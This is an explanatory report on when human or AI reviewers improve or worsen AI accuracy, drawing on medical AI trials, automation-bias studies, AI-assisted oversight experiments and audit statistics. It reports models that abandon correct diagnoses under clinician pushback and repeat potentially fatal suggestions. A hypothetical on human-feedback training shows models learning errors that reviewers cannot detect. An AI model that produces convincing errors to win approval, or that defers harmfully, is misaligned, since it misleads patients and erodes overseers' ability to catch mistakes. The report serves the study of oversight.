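The method estimates how reliable each reference program is before using it to build tests. A model writes several of these programs, and the software runs them all on up to about a thousand random inputs, recording whether each program's output matches the most common one. A statistical procedure called Dawid–Skene uses these records to estimate how often each program is wrong. It was designed for human annotators who might make mistakes, and it doesn't assume that the majority is always right. The system builds its tests from the program with the lowest estimated error rate, but if none seems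 reliable enough, it uses none of them.

But the calculation assumes that the programs' errors are independent once the true state of each input is known. Programs written by the same model can all be based on the same misreading of the problem, in which case they will agree on the wrong output and look reliable. Running the code provides evidence about what a program does, but deciding what it should do still depends on the model's interpretation of the problem. A test written this way is therefore only partly independent of the model's own judgment.

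## When does a human reviewer make a good AI system worse?

A human reviewer makes an AI system less accurate when they overrule its correct outputs more often than they correct its wrong ones. This is most likely when the system is better at the task than the reviewer, and the reviewer can't tell which of them is right when they disagree.

A reviewer can also fail by approving wrong outputs, but that can't lower accuracy below what the AI achieves alone. A reviewer who approved everything would have a correction rate and a damage rate of zero, so the outputs would not change. The review would still take time, and it could do harm indirectly if people trusted the system with riskier work because they believed someone was checking it.

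### Overruling a better system

Suppose an AI system answers 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a doctor working alone would get 80% right, with errors independent of the system's. The doctor will disagree with 40 of the system's 50 wrong answers and with 190 of its 950 correct ones. If the doctor overrules the system at every disagreement, accuracy will fall to 80%, the same as the doctor working alone. A more selective doctor could improve on the system's accuracy, but would have to be more than 4.75 times as likely to act on a correct disagreement as on a mistaken one.

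In experiments, people tend to improve the results of AI systems that perform worse than they do and to worsen the results of systems that perform better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

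| People and AI together, compared with | Effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, so the last row mostly describes cases where the AI was better than the person deciding.

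One of the experiments tested different tasks with the same design and an equally accurate AI (73%). People classified 81% of bird pictures correctly on their own and 90% with the AI's suggestions. That was 17 points better than the AI alone, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI's suggestions. That was four points worse than the AI alone, so they must have changed at least one in 18 of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

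The type of task made a significant difference, but showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not. Combining people and AI reduced performance when people chose among fixed options (−0.27), as they do when approving or rejecting an output. It seemed to improve performance when people created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), but that estimate rests on 34 comparisons and could be due to chance.

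The loss persists with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). But only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Both analyses also use a demanding baseline. When the two solo scores are close, picking the higher one will favor the score that was raised by chance.

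### Would doctors make medical AI worse?

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors applied this pattern to medicine in a JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that AI already matches or outperforms doctors at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by guideline and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as models improve and doctors lose skills they no longer practice. AI alone does better than people and AI together wherever it consistently does better than people alone, so they conclude that doctors who step in to correct the AI will probably make its results worse.

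Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out some of the evidence. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. About three-quarters of studies on algorithm aversion have found that people tend to override a program's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, and this tendency is strongest among experts.

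The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies by Peng Liu and colleagues. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Fitton, 2025) reproduces the review's abstract. AI improved doctors' performance, especially that of junior doctors, but teams rarely did better than both the doctor alone and the AI alone. Doctors improved more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgment first. Medical Economics reports that teams "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor the better of the doctor and the AI. This is weaker than the essay's claim, because a doctor can fail to improve the AI's accuracy without reducing it.

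epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out that newer models have already replaced the ones in these studies. This objection may help the essay's case, since a better model leaves fewer errors for a doctor to fix. But doctors may also overrule a better model less often, so the old damage rates may not apply either. The same synopsis notes that one of the four authors runs an AI clinic company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

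A bigger weakness is that nearly all the data come from written cases and simulated patients. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, nearly half of which used exam-style questions. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* adds that improving a measurable step doesn't necessarily improve care. In a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI support tool improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed.

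Most of these experiments also study advice rather than oversight. A doctor who takes advice has to write the answer, and can lose the benefit of a good model by asking it the wrong question or skimming its reply. In oversight, the model's answer stands unless the doctor changes it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92%, and doctors who used it reached 76%. One proposed explanation is that the doctors lacked skill in prompting it, a skill they wouldn't need to overrule its answers.

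*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with the same cases and 70 doctors. A version of GPT-4 analyzed each case separately from the doctor, then listed where the two analyses agreed and disagreed and criticized both. Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly better than doctors using it, although a trial of this size could easily miss a difference of a few points. How doctors used the model probably explains much of the gap in the earlier trial.

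Combining human and AI judgments can also improve accuracy. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of doctors and AI models outperformed either kind alone, because doctors and models make different errors. This shows that doctors know things the models don't. But pooling diagnoses gives no single person a veto, so the result doesn't show that a doctor reviewing a model's answers will know which ones to change.

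### Approving wrong answers

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested how easily doctors accept bad advice by giving 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases each. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations. The others got recommendations that contained deliberate, serious errors in three of the six cases.

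Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1%. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14 points for reasoning and 18 points for first-choice diagnosis. If the whole loss occurred on the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was about twice as large.

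The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, but the trial can't establish that because it only compared good advice with bad. Anyone who gives sensible weight to a usually reliable source will do worse when the source is wrong. Automation bias means neglecting contrary evidence that one would otherwise have noticed. Testing for it would require at least a third group with no advice, to show whether doctors did worse with bad advice than on their own. Ciatto and colleagues came closer in their test of computer-aided detection, because the same radiologists read each mammogram with and without the software. When they used it, they reported suspicions less often for cancers it had left unmarked.

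The result is rather encouraging as a test of oversight. If each planted error made the recommended diagnosis wrong, a doctor who accepted every recommendation would have been right at most half the time. The doctors were right 76% of the time, so they must have rejected or ignored much of the bad advice.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the judgments of three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The ratings may have reduced automation bias, but they also flagged suspect recommendations, which alone could explain the gain.

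### More checking, more confidence

Reviewers can work hard and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often did not run the one test that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence hardly changed from task to task, even though the share of defects they found varied widely.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately people judge an AI's answers after checking them carefully. They had 106 freelancers judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and GPT-4 was right on 75%. The freelancers knew that it was usually but not always right. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, or about 16 hours each, and were right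 74% of the time. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, and this group was right 73% of the time.

Researching GPT-4's answer made the freelancers more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat, but not enough to do better than accepting every answer. The test was hard because most of the freelancers were not experts in these fields.

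The same researchers also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. On the test of factual knowledge, people did best when they sent no messages at all, and conversations that led to a right answer were shorter (4.5 messages from the person, on average) than those that led to a wrong one (5.6). These findings cast doubt on the idea, which the experiment had seemed to support, that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do by questioning it closely.

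Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy does better than either the person or the model alone as long as people know some things the model doesn't, but it helps less as the model improves. The message counts are only suggestive, because people probably also wrote more when a question was hard. On a second test, about long stories that people had no time to read in full, the length of the conversation made no difference.

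In a new experiment with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. Reviewers who could question it freely were right only 69% of the time, so they would have done better by approving every answer. When people also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers, they were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

### Helping reviewers with AI

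Another AI system could help people who struggle to check AI output. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,957 questions like those AI overseers face, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is dangerous. Sampura Research led the study, with contributors from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and usually used the most common answer among three people.

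One group worked unaided. A second group saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. A third group worked with Google's Gemini, which split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table compares people's answers with the answers the same models gave on their own. The bottom row is calculated from the published percentages.

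| | Sonnet: people unaided | Sonnet: people aided | Gemini: people unaided | Gemini: people aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Accuracy where the model was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people's answers became more like the model's. If their answers always replaced the model's, the help would lower both the correction rate and the damage rate. With Gemini, the net effect would be slightly positive. Gemini alone was right about 63% of the time, while aided people were a percentage point more accurate than the model and unaided people a point less accurate.

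The help reduced the value of having a person involved. A perfect judge, who always picked the right answer when either Sonnet or the people had it, would reach 78.0% with unaided people but only about 72% with aided people. Unaided people were also more useful partners than a second model, since a perfect judge choosing between Sonnet and Gemini would reach 74.9%. No such judge exists, and the automatic rules that Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between people and models gained nothing on average.

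Offering alternatives didn't prevent people from following the model. On questions about deception, Sonnet's top candidate was sometimes wrong when the right answer was also on the list. In those cases, only 11% of the people who picked from the list chose the right answer, even though they couldn't see which candidate Sonnet had ranked first. On questions about detailed but unsafe plans for an AI agent, people recognized the danger 89.7% of the time unaided, and 81.2% or 84.9% of the time with help.

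Shi and colleagues did not treat this as a randomized trial, so differences between the groups may explain some of the changes. The assistants also couldn't search the web, whereas the models in the comparison could on two of the eight question sets. On one of those two, Sonnet's suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 26 points, which may reflect that particular assistant more than AI help in general.

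### When the reviewer's opinion changes the model's

So far the AI's answer has stayed fixed while a person judged it, but in practice a doctor may tell the model what they think and ask again. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult published cases. Each model listed possible diagnoses, first from the case alone and then with a clinician's reasoning added. Each model had instructions to do its own analysis.

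Expert reasoning raised the share of lists that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 points on average. Some of this gain probably came from copying, because the expert's own list included the right diagnosis. When the clinician's reasoning left out the right diagnosis, the share fell by an average of 5.4 points. It fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and barely fell for Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers then had a simulated clinician argue with the model. They measured how often the model accepted an argument for the right diagnosis after starting with a wrong one, and how often it accepted an argument for a plausible wrong diagnosis after starting with the right one. These are the correction and damage rates for a human challenge, except that the two cases differed in the clinician's argument as well as the model's starting answer.

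| Model | Accepted a correct argument when wrong | Accepted a wrong argument when right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

After arguing with a clinician, GPT-4o was right about as often as the clinician, so it offered hardly any protection against the clinician's mistakes. Extended reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct. A wrong claim was usually more persuasive when it came with reasons, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct diagnosis more often after a bare assertion (74%) than after a reasoned argument (43%).

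Models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Of the next steps that doctors had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once over 20 runs. When the researchers added a sentence in which the clinician admitted to being unsure, the three models they tested this way recovered most of the lost diagnoses and kept the benefit of expert input.

The order of work matters for the same reason. In a sample of 58 cases from Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor may mistake that agreement for an independent second opinion when the AI is partly repeating the doctor's own diagnoses.

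### When approval becomes a training target

Developers also use people's judgments to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. A reviewer's mistakes then affect future outputs as well as the one under review.

This can weaken oversight even while the model improves. Suppose, for example, that reviewers approve 90% of correct answers, 10% of obviously wrong ones and 80% of convincingly wrong ones, and that training makes the model produce the three kinds in the same proportions as they appear among the approved answers.

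| | Before training (of 100) | Approved | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 63 | 86% |
| Obviously wrong | 20 | 2 | 3% |
| Convincingly wrong | 10 | 8 | 11% |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 86%, but the reviewers now reject only 34% of wrong answers, down from 67%. Their judgment hasn't changed, but training has removed the errors they could see and left most of the ones they couldn't. If they approved convincing errors more readily than correct answers, further rounds of training would eventually lower accuracy too, while the approval rate kept rising.

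AI help for reviewers could make this worse. Shi and colleagues warn that if the help leads people to repeat a model's errors, their feedback may reward incorrect or unsafe behavior. Their results show that the feedback would contain such errors, but they did not train a model on it to see what the model would learn. Lopez and colleagues likewise attribute much of the models' tendency to agree with clinicians to training designed for consumer products, but they compared finished models and did not test the effect of training. If they are right, people's past approval has made some models less able to correct a reviewer who is wrong.

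### What the rules require

Many rules and official recommendations call for a human reviewer anyway. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime relies on. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation provides for human intervention in certain automated decisions, and Article 14 of the AI Act sets oversight requirements for high-risk systems. The book argues that oversight is real only if reviewers know they may override the system, have practiced on cases where it is wrong, can see the system's limits when they decide, and don't suffer professionally for slowing things down.

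The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use, according to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026). The paper objects that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. It describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool has flagged it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag could mean an unnecessary biopsy, but overruling it means extra paperwork, reassuring the patient and, if the tool turns out to be right, legal liability. A doctor in that position has good reason to approve the output whether or not it is correct.

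## Can the harm be predicted before review is put into use?

A trial on a few hundred representative outputs can usually show whether a review step is likely to do serious harm, but the result applies only to that step on the same kind of work. Researchers have also looked for general rules that would cover new models and tasks, but these are much less reliable.

### Running a paired audit

A paired audit has five steps:

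1. Draw a random sample of outputs from the work the system will actually do. A sample of unusually hard cases will contain too many errors and make review look better than it is.
2. Write down the rule for scoring an output as right or wrong before looking at any results, including how to score missing or unreadable answers.
3. Fix every detail of the review step: the reviewer, the instructions, what the reviewer sees, and the rule for acting on a verdict.
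4. Run the review, keep both versions of each output, and score both by the same rule. If people do the scoring, they shouldn't know which version came first.
5. Count the outputs that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Then calculate the correction rate, the damage rate, the net change in accuracy and its margin of error.

The third step is included because seemingly trivial details can change the rates. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 wrote four answers to each of 200 math word problems, and Qwen 2.5 chose one of them. The first answer written counted as the original, and choosing any other counted as a revision. Qwen chose the original 79% of the time when it was listed first, but only 28% of the time when Reitich shuffled the list, because Qwen still tended to pick whichever answer came first. With shuffling, the estimated correction rate rose from 26% to 35%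 and the damage rate from 2% to 8%. Accuracy fell only from 79.5% to 77.0%, so anyone looking at accuracy alone would have missed most of the change.

### A worked example

Suppose an audit covers 500 outputs, of which 475 (95%) are right before review. Review corrects 10 of the 25 wrong outputs (40%) and spoils 24 of the 475 right ones (5%). The system ends up with 14 fewer right answers, a loss of 2.8 points. (With a damage rate of exactly 5%, the expected loss is 2.75 points.)

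If review corrects *C* outputs and damages *D* out of *n*, an approximate 95% interval for the change in accuracy is:

(*C* − *D*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*C* + *D* − (*C* − *D*)²/*n*) / *n*

Here that gives a loss of between about 0.5 and 5 points. The audit is good evidence that review does harm, but it doesn't show whether the harm is minor or serious. Even this much precision depends on scoring the same outputs before and after review. If the team had scored 500 outputs before review and a different 500 afterward, the margin of error would have been about three points either way, and the same loss could have been due to chance.

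The correction rate is much less certain than the damage rate because it rests on only 25 wrong outputs. Its 95% interval runs from about 23% to 59%, compared with 3.4% to 7.4% for the damage rate. This uncertainty matters little for a system with 95% accuracy, where predicted accuracy after review varies by less than two percentage points across the interval. For a system with 70% accuracy and the same rates, it varies by about 11 points. The estimated break-even accuracy is also uncertain, ranging from 82% to 92% even if the damage rate is exactly right.

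The more accurate a system is, the harder it is to measure how often a reviewer corrects its errors. Estimating that rate to within ten percentage points would take about 92 wrong outputs, which means scoring more than 1,800 outputs at 95% accuracy and more than 9,000 at 99%.

### Scoring errors that look like corrections

When software reads a model's final answer, it usually counts an answer it can't find as wrong. If the model states its answer more clearly the second time, its score rises even though it hasn't changed its mind. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured this effect by splitting the change in accuracy into three parts:

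total change = change among answers readable both times + gain from answers that became readable − loss from answers that became unreadable

Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, scored 8.0 points higher on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, after reviewing its answers. But 23% of its first answers had been unreadable, and the ones that became readable added 10.7 points. Where the first and reviewed answers were both readable, review lowered the score by 2.3 points.

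Formatting can also create a false loss. With an earlier set of prompts, the same model often ran out of space before giving its final answer, and review appeared to lower its accuracy by 5.3 points.

When an unreadable answer becomes readable, the model may also have changed its answer. To test this, Chen and colleagues took the reasoning that the models had already written and forced each model to finish with a valid answer. The largest gain in the main experiment, Qwen3.5-9B's on MMLU, fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. In the six cases where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, the forced format removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the change among readable answers. (The paper gives the number of cases as 14 in one place and eight in another, but only six in its results meet that threshold.) Formatting therefore explains most of these gains, but perhaps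 not all.

The same researchers repeated a published method that prompts a model to keep its answer if it is confident and otherwise update it. The method had raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on math problems from 74.9% to 78.5%. With the same prompts, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.2% overall but rose half a point among readable answers. The method puts the final answer between double hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings.

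Repairing an answer's formatting helps if other software has to read the answer. But a stricter output format would help just as much, without giving a reviewer the chance to make right answers wrong. Once someone fixes the format, review no longer provides this gain, and a forecast based on it will be wrong.

Many tasks have no fixed answer that software can check outputs against, so researchers often use another model as the judge. Even a good judge can distort an audit of a strong system. In the worked example, a judge that misjudges 5% of outputs would correctly reject about 24 of the 25 wrong ones, but it would also reject about 24 right ones, so about half of the apparent errors would be right answers. If review reworded some of those right answers and the judge accepted the new wording, the audit would count the changes as corrections.

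Judges can also become less accurate as the models they judge improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the right answer from a pair, using hard math problems answered by older, weaker models. When tested on answers from stronger models, all nine combinations of judge and training method lost accuracy, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

Judges trained on the stronger models' answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on those answers. This suggests that outdated training caused part of the loss, not just the difficulty of the stronger models' mistakes. The study covers only specially trained judges, but Zhou and colleagues found that general-purpose models also miss more of a strong model's errors. Anyone who reuses an AI judge after changing the system it judges should therefore have people recheck a sample of its verdicts.

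### Applying the estimates to new work

Reitich tested how well measured rates predict results on new problems. The problems were computer-generated arithmetic at five depths (levels of nested calculation). In the review step, Mistral solved a problem again after seeing Llama 3.2's solution. Reitich estimated the rates from two sets of problems and used them to predict accuracy on a third, first with all five depths in equal numbers and then with only one depth at a time. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

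| New problems | One pair of rates for all depths | Separate rates for each depth |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix of depths | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| One depth only, average | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| One depth only, worst depth | 14.1 | 9.9 |

The forecasts were very good when the mix stayed the same, partly because errors at different depths cancelled out. They became unreliable when the mix changed, and using separate rates for each depth removed only about half the error. The forecasts also used the true initial accuracy on the new problems. In practice, someone would have to score a sample of new outputs to estimate it.

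Separate rates for each type of problem also helped predict the effect of two review steps in a row. When Qwen 2.5 checked and corrected Mistral's revised answers, a forecast that combined the average rates for each step was 12 points too high on problems involving pairs of equations. With rates specific to those problems, the forecast was less than two points too high.

Real tasks are rarely labeled by difficulty. Reitich looked for a visible feature that could substitute for such a label, using 1,319 GSM8K problems on which Qwen chose between two of Llama's answers. Of the six features compared, the number of sentences best separated helpful from harmful review, while the length of the question made no detectable difference. Review appeared to help on problems of up to five sentences and to hurt on those with more. This is weak evidence, because Reitich chose the feature after comparing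 all six on the same problems, and the loss on the 134 problems with the most sentences was only three answers.

### Predicting which items to review

Even if a review step does harm on average, it may help on some items. A gate tries to find these in advance. If it sends a share *s* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the right ones to review, the identity for the change in accuracy becomes:

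change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*sc* − *pfd*

In the worked example, the gate has to be about 2.4 times as likely to send a wrong output to review as a right one for review not to lower accuracy. If it sends 60% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, review will correct six outputs and spoil two or three. Accuracy rises by about 0.7 points instead of falling by 2.8. This assumes that the selected outputs are as easy to fix and to spoil as the others, which may not be true if a model is unsure mainly of the questions it can't answer.

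Zhang trained gates to predict from a model's first answer whether revising it would help. The gates used signals such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the expected format. The table compares four of the gates with the two simplest policies.

| Model and task | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
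| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |

The first gate was clearly better than either always revising or never revising, and the third missed a gain of 28 points. The other two show why a gate should be compared with both policies. Llama's gate scored 26 points higher than Llama's first answers, but always revising would have gained nearly as much. The last gate scored 40 points higher than always revising, but never revising would have scored higher still.

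For each of 82 combinations of model and task, Zhang also recorded which policy a selection procedure chose. It chose the gate in 50 cases, the policy of always revising in 22, and the policy of never revising in 10. In 10 of the 82 cases, the chosen policy did worse than the first answers.

Zhang calls these results exploratory because, for some gates, the surviving records don't show that the test questions were separate from the training questions. In three cases, the records indicate that the gate sent every item to review, yet its accuracy differs from that of always revising, which is impossible if both figures describe the same items. Training a gate also requires questions with known answers, and Zhang didn't test whether a gate trained for one model or task works for another.

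Chen and colleagues found that a gate could gain much less. They examined 25 combinations of model and task, counting only answers that were readable both times. The larger models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, changed so few of these answers that even a perfect gate was unlikely to gain more than 3.6 points over the better of the two simple policies. The smallest models changed more answers, usually for the worse, but their confidence was too weak a predictor of which changes would help. Only one combination looked promising. When the researchers tested a gate there on new questions, using a signal they had fixed in advance, it gained half a point, which was not significantly better than choosing the same number of items at random.

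### Finding where a person can add something

A gate can also send cases to a person. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) proposes a method for finding cases where human judgment adds information that algorithms lack. The method first groups cases that the available algorithms can't tell apart, meaning that within a group no algorithm's predictions are more than weakly related to the truth. It then checks whether the person's judgments track the truth within that group.

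If so, the person must have information, or a way of using it, that the algorithms lack. Alur and colleagues prove that a simple formula based on the person's judgments will then have a lower squared error in that group than any of the algorithms. Apart from a small approximation error, it is lower by at least four times the square of the covariance (a measure of how closely the judgments and the truth vary together).

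They applied the method to 500 chest X-rays, with eight algorithms and three radiologists looking for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Over all the images, the radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But in a group of 148 images, nearly 30% of the total, all eight algorithms reported a collapse in every image. On these images, each radiologist's judgments correlated better with the truth than any algorithm's.

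The correlation doesn't mean the radiologists should have had the final say. The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, show what would have happened if each radiologist had overruled the algorithms.

| | False alarms corrected (of 42) | Real cases wrongly cleared (of 106) | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | +1 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | −9 |
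| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | +1 |

All three radiologists knew something the algorithms didn't, but none would have improved accuracy by more than one image in 148. Their opinions would be more useful combined with other evidence, such as an examination of the patient. Still, agreement among models doesn't prove that checking is unnecessary, since all eight algorithms agreed on every image in this group and were wrong on 28% of them.

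The comparison may make the radiologists look somewhat more accurate than they are, because they were judged against the majority opinion of five other radiologists. The method also requires cases with known outcomes and relies on future cases being similar.

### Predictors across models and tasks

Some studies look for patterns that would help someone choose a reviewer before running a trial. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. In their setup, one model answers a question and another accepts or rejects the answer. After a rejection, the first model tries again. They predict the benefit with a quantity called verifier gain:

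verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − initial accuracy

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 63 right ones and 9 wrong ones, so 87.5% of accepted answers are right and the verifier gain is 17.5 points. Lu and colleagues compared forecasts of this kind with actual results for 144 pairs of models. The forecasts were closer to the results when the first model could make ten attempts than when it could make three.

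The forecast needs only one round of verdicts on scored answers, but it can be far too optimistic. If a model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, the predicted gain from the same verifier is 25 points. The real gain is zero, because more attempts never turn a wrong answer into a right one.

Lu and colleagues found that verifiers helped most when they came from a different family of models, and least when a model checked its own answers. The benefit shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike, and it was larger for math and logic than for other tasks. Models trained to reason gained little from checking themselves, and their first answers often already contained phrases such as "let me check" (96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families). These patterns are useful for choosing which reviewers to try first,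 but they may not apply to reviewers that rewrite answers, because in this study wrongly rejecting a right answer only led to another attempt.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how whole teams of AI agents would perform. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, they compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations of model, team and task, with similar computing budgets for all configurations of a given task. They estimate that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Their predictive model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations they had held back for testing, compared with 20% for random choice.

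The 45% threshold is a rough guide at best, because it depends on an estimated effect of team size that could be positive, negative or zero. Single agents succeeded on 63% of office tasks, well above the threshold, yet one kind of team did slightly better. On command-line tasks, single agents succeeded 34% of the time, below the threshold, yet one kind of team did 19% worse in relative terms.

Task structure seems to matter at least as much as starting accuracy. Teams of agents improved financial analysis by 57% to 81%, because they could research different parts at the same time, but made planning in the game Minecraft 39% to 70% worse, because each step depends on the one before.

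The statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in performance among the held-back configurations. A much simpler version, based only on the AI model's general ability and the number of tools and agents, explained 36%. The held-back configurations also came from the same six sets of tasks as the rest, so the 87% doesn't show how well the method would work on a new kind of task.

The 45% figure is not a break-even accuracy for review in general, because these teams also divided up work and exchanged messages, which uses up a limited budget even when nobody corrects anything. The break-even accuracies calculated earlier for self-checks ranged from 25% to 94%, depending on the model and task.

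### What can be known without scored answers

One can count how many outputs the review changes without knowing which answers are right. If it changes 2% of them, accuracy can't rise or fall by more than two percentage points. One can also compare the number of unreadable answers before and after review to spot a formatting effect early.

The number of answers changed by review can sometimes prove that review does harm, if the initial accuracy is roughly known, perhaps from an earlier test. Suppose each question has one right answer and 25 of 500 answers are wrong. If review changes 60 answers, at most 25 of the changes can be corrections, so at least 35 right answers have become wrong, a net loss of at least ten. In general, review of such questions must lower accuracy if it changes more than twice as many answers as were initially wrong.

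A small amount of scoring can settle many of the remaining cases, because only the answers that review changes need to be scored to find its net effect. In the worked example, review corrected 10 answers and spoiled 24, and it may have replaced some of the other 15 wrong answers with different wrong ones, so at most 49 of the 500 questions would need scoring. This saves little when review rewords almost every output, and it doesn't provide the correction and damage rates needed to predict the effect at a different initial accuracy.

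Another option is to plant known errors in some outputs and see how many the reviewer fixes. This can overestimate the reviewer, because models may miss natural errors more often than planted ones, as they did in Tsui's experiments. It also doesn't measure the damage a reviewer does to correct outputs, which requires a set of outputs that someone has confirmed are right before the review.

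## How should oversight be fitted to the model under review?

Oversight should depend on which errors a model makes and how review affects its correct answers. Designing it involves six choices, each of which needs a measurement on the model's own outputs.

| Choice | Measurement that should decide it |
|---|---|
| Whether to review at all | Initial accuracy, compared with the break-even accuracy for this reviewer and this model |
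| Which outputs to review | How much more often the model is wrong when there is a warning sign, such as a high risk score |
| Who reviews them | Whether the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those particular outputs |
| What evidence a change requires | The share of the model's errors that the evidence exposes, and the share of its correct outputs that it wrongly condemns |
| How far the reviewer may change an output | The damage rate when the reviewer rewrites, compared with when it can only flag or reject |
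| When to stop | The correction and damage rates in each round |

### Choosing outputs by risk
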